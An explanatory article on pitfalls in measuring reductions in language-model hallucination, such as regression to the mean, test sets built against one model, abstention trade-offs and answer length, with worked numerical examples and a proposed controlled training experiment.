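OpenAI has repeatedly tested new models on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. When it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI reported that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and that its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 7.5% chance of being false. Then 79% of answers contain at least one error. If the chance falls by a third, to 5%, then 64% of answers still do, a reduction of only 19%. These rates are illustrative, because real errors aren't independent and OpenAI's announcement gave only the relative changes. But they show why a user who needs an entirely correct report benefits less than the figure for claims suggests.

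Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on especially challenging flagged conversations. The new model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on a separate set of high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance.

For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked whether each answer contained any factual error and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. It also found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI warned that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the set is meant to capture cases prone to hallucination.

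The two scores can differ, because an assistant can stop repeating a flagged error and still give a wrong answer. Suppose the old assistant wrongly reported 21 strokes in the treated group, and the new one gives the right count but says the two-year trial lasted five years. A developer who reported only repeated errors would count the new answer as a success.

These evaluations don't show that training on user reports caused the gains, because successive models can also differ in size, original training data, reinforcement learning and use of search. Size alone seems to matter, since OpenAI found that larger GPT-5.6 models tended to be more factual than smaller ones. The amount of reasoning matters too, as Astra's advantage was largest at very low reasoning settings. To isolate the effect of the reports, OpenAI would have had to train two otherwise identical models, one with the reports and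 one without.

A better-known figure for Astra probably measures false claims about its own abilities, such as being able to open a file, rather than errors about what a paper found. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". OpenAI also says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of these two scores.

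Even that figure was unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the page to show that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours of the launch and later went back to 4.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back, so Astra's advantage grew from about threefold to almost fivefold, then shrank again. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. That much noise hardly matters for a score of 90%, but it is as large as an error rate of 4%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card didn't give the number of test items. Without it, readers can't calculate how much of a difference could be due to chance.

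### Rerunning the old model

A test made from past errors has a bias that makes almost any new model look better. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions. On 100 hard ones it is wrong 80% of the time, and on the other 900 it is wrong 5% of the time. The expected number of errors in one run is:

> 100 × 0.80 + 900 × 0.05 = 80 + 45 = 125

The developer saves those 125 questions as a test set and runs the same assistant on them again, without any further training. The expected number of errors is now:

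> 80 × 0.80 + 45 × 0.05 = 64 + 2.25 ≈ 66

Errors appear to have fallen by 47% because of regression to the mean, although the assistant hasn't changed. The 45 errors on easy questions were mostly bad luck, and the assistant gets nearly all of those questions right on the second attempt.

Suppose a new model makes 50 errors on the same 125 questions. The old model would make only about 66 errors if it tried again, so the new model reduces errors on these questions by about 25%. A fair comparison therefore requires rerunning the old model, because using its original 125 errors would overstate the reduction as 60%.

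The same applies to user reports. Each one records an occasion when the assistant was wrong, and some of those errors would disappear if the user asked again. OpenAI apparently avoids this problem by comparing each new model with an earlier one on the same conversations. It notes that its comparison values come from recent versions of the earlier models.

For an assistant that searches the web, both models should also run at the same time and with the same search tool. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its results on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts online, that it had tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2, so the scores also reflected changes to its search system and to the internet. Developers can remove this difference by giving both models the same saved pages. This only tests how well the models read, so developers still need a live search test to measure how well they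 search.

### Tests built against one model

Rerunning the old model removes the effect of luck, but the questions are still ones that model is especially likely to get wrong. Suppose another company's model also gets 125 of the 1,000 questions wrong on average, but its errors are unrelated to the old model's. On the 125 questions that the old model got wrong, the other model would still have an error rate of 12.5%, so it would make about 16 errors. The old model would make 66 on a rerun. It would seem to make about four times as many errors as the other model, even though the two are equally accurate on the full set.

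Real models share many weaknesses, so the gap would usually be smaller, but it is still large enough to mislead. Two of the best-known tests of factual accuracy have this bias.

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test built around common misconceptions, has 817 questions. Its creators tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. GPT-3's score on the full set therefore depends partly on how they chose the questions, and a different model could score higher without being more truthful in general.

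OpenAI published SimpleQA in 2024, with 4,326 short questions that each have a single answer. Question writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write another question unless at least one answer was wrong. This put those versions of GPT-4 at a disadvantage against models from other companies. The bias matters less when neither model being compared was used to select questions, though a model closely derived from GPT-4 may have some of the same gaps in knowledge. Both tests are public, so their questions and answers can end up in later models' training data.

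OpenAI acknowledges that the jailbreak tests for Astra have the same bias. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of the harmful requests, which OpenAI expected because the attacking models had designed the prompts to work on earlier GPT models.

The flagged conversations are probably biased against OpenAI's earlier models, since users flagged them while talking to those models. If many of the flags came from GPT-5.5, a comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would favour Sol. The bias especially affects the score for repeating a flagged error, because by definition one of the earlier models made that error. Sol improved slightly on errors of any kind and more on repeated errors, which could mean that it learned from such cases or that it makes different mistakes from its predecessors.

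A fair comparison can use errors from both models. In the example above, the developer would collect the 125 questions that each model got wrong and rerun both models on both sets. Each model would make about 66 errors on its own set and 16 on the other's, so both would total about 82. For new adversarial questions, the writers can spend equal time on each model without knowing which one they are questioning. The developer can then compare how many attempts it took to find a confirmed error in each model.

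### Right, wrong and abstained

An assistant can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, or give more right answers by guessing more, and a single percentage may not show either change.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how Mythos 5.1 performed on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that models have to answer from memory. Anthropic graded each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, was 0.57. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

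Anyone who saw only the correct answers would conclude that the new model was better, and anyone who saw only the incorrect ones would conclude that it was worse. The net score suggests that little has changed. These made-up results for 1,000 questions show the same pattern:

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 770 |
| Wrong | 120 | 200 |
| Abstained | 180 | 30 |
| Net score | 0.58 | 0.57 |
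| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 85% | 79% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 40% | 87% |

In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If a wrong answer instead cancels three right answers, the cautious model scores 0.34 and the bold model scores 0.17. Readers can use the three separate counts to apply whatever penalty they choose.

The last row of the table shows why a model can lead one ranking and do badly in another. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but only 15th for its "non-hallucination rate", which depends on how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. Fable 5 answered more questions correctly than the other models, but was less likely than many of them to abstain when it didn't have the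 correct answer.

AA-Omniscience gives models no sources, so it doesn't measure how faithfully an assistant reads a paper. For a research assistant, the counts also have to separate questions the sources answer from those they don't, since abstaining is correct only when the sources have no answer. A developer who adds all the abstentions together can't tell whether the assistant has become more careful or just less useful.

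### Counting claims

Evaluating long answers requires counting both true and false claims. Suppose the old assistant makes 20 claims per answer, two of them false, and the new one makes ten, one of them false. The number of false claims has halved, but their share is still 10%, and the user gets nine true claims instead of 18. Rewarding accuracy can also shorten answers, so a drop in the number of errors may come entirely from the assistant making fewer claims.

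Shorter answers could account for part of the gain reported for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI described the model's answers as tighter, and DataNorth AI's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* says they use roughly 30% fewer words than those of GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether "37.3% fewer inaccurate claims" refers to the number of false claims or to their share of all claims. If it refers to the number, and total claims also fell by 30%, then the share of false claims fell by only about 10%, because 0.627 divided by 0.70 is 0.90. By the same calculation, the 52.5% reduction on high-stakes prompts would mean the share fell by about 32%. However, the answers in these tests may not have been 30% shorter, and a shorter answer can contain just as many claims if the model cuts only padding.

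Longer answers can also score higher when a test rewards covering required items. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, gives marks for each item on a checklist. To adjust for length, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points from a model's score out of 100 for every 500 characters by which its average answer exceeds 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and Sol's averaged 1,764, so the adjustment lowered GPT-5.1's score to 50.9 and raised Sol's to 57.0.

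Such an adjustment depends on the size of the deduction, and a long answer may not deserve one if the user needs the detail. For a research assistant, it is more informative to report how many supported and unsupported claims each answer makes and how many of the necessary points it covers. The last count matters because an assistant could keep the number of claims constant by replacing difficult ones with trivial ones, for example by leaving out the 43% reduction and adding that a stroke affects the brain.

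The accuracy of the error counts depends on the checker, which should compare each claim with the source without access to the name of the model that wrote the answer. Asking a language model which of two answers is better doesn't replace this check, because the model can miss a correction it couldn't have made itself. Reviewers should also check a sample of the verdicts by hand, with equal numbers from the old and new models, in case the checker makes more mistakes on one model's style of writing.

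### Isolating the effect of each signal

To find out what adversarial questions and user reports each contribute, a developer would train several versions of one assistant from the same starting point. Only the training data would differ, for example:

| Version | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Confirmed user reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| With adversarial questions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
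| With user reports | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| With both | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Every version gets the same number of examples, the same training method and the same computing power. The same checkers should also write or confirm the answers in all three columns. If they checked only the user reports, an improvement might come from better answers in the training data rather than from what users reported.

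Researchers then run all four versions on the four tests. If training on adversarial questions alone removes five errors per 1,000 claims and training on user reports alone removes four, training on both should remove about nine if the two signals correct different errors. If it removes only five, the reports probably add little to the adversarial questions. The results may also differ between tests. For example, training on user reports might reduce errors on held-out reports but not in unfamiliar fields.

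Each version needs several training runs, because chance can have a large effect. In Kongsilp's simulations, some runs collapsed while others with the same set-up did well. With three runs each, the experiment would require training 12 models, which is affordable for a small open model but expensive for a leading one.

To test whether the reports themselves matter, the developer could train one more version with 1,000 randomly chosen answers in place of the 1,000 reported ones. These answers would have been given to the same kinds of users, and they would be checked and corrected in the same way. If this version did just as well, the benefit would come from training on real questions, and the developer wouldn't need to wait for reports.

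No published study appears to have run this experiment on a research assistant. Kaushik and colleagues came closest for adversarial questions, since they kept the passages and the number of questions the same, but had no user reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared selected conversations with random ones but didn't measure faithfulness to sources.

The same number of examples can also cost different amounts. In the 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an adversarial statement cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one. User reports are free to collect but need checking. At a precision of 34%, a checker must review about 2,900 reports to confirm 1,000. A developer choosing which signal to pay for should therefore repeat the comparison with equal budgets.
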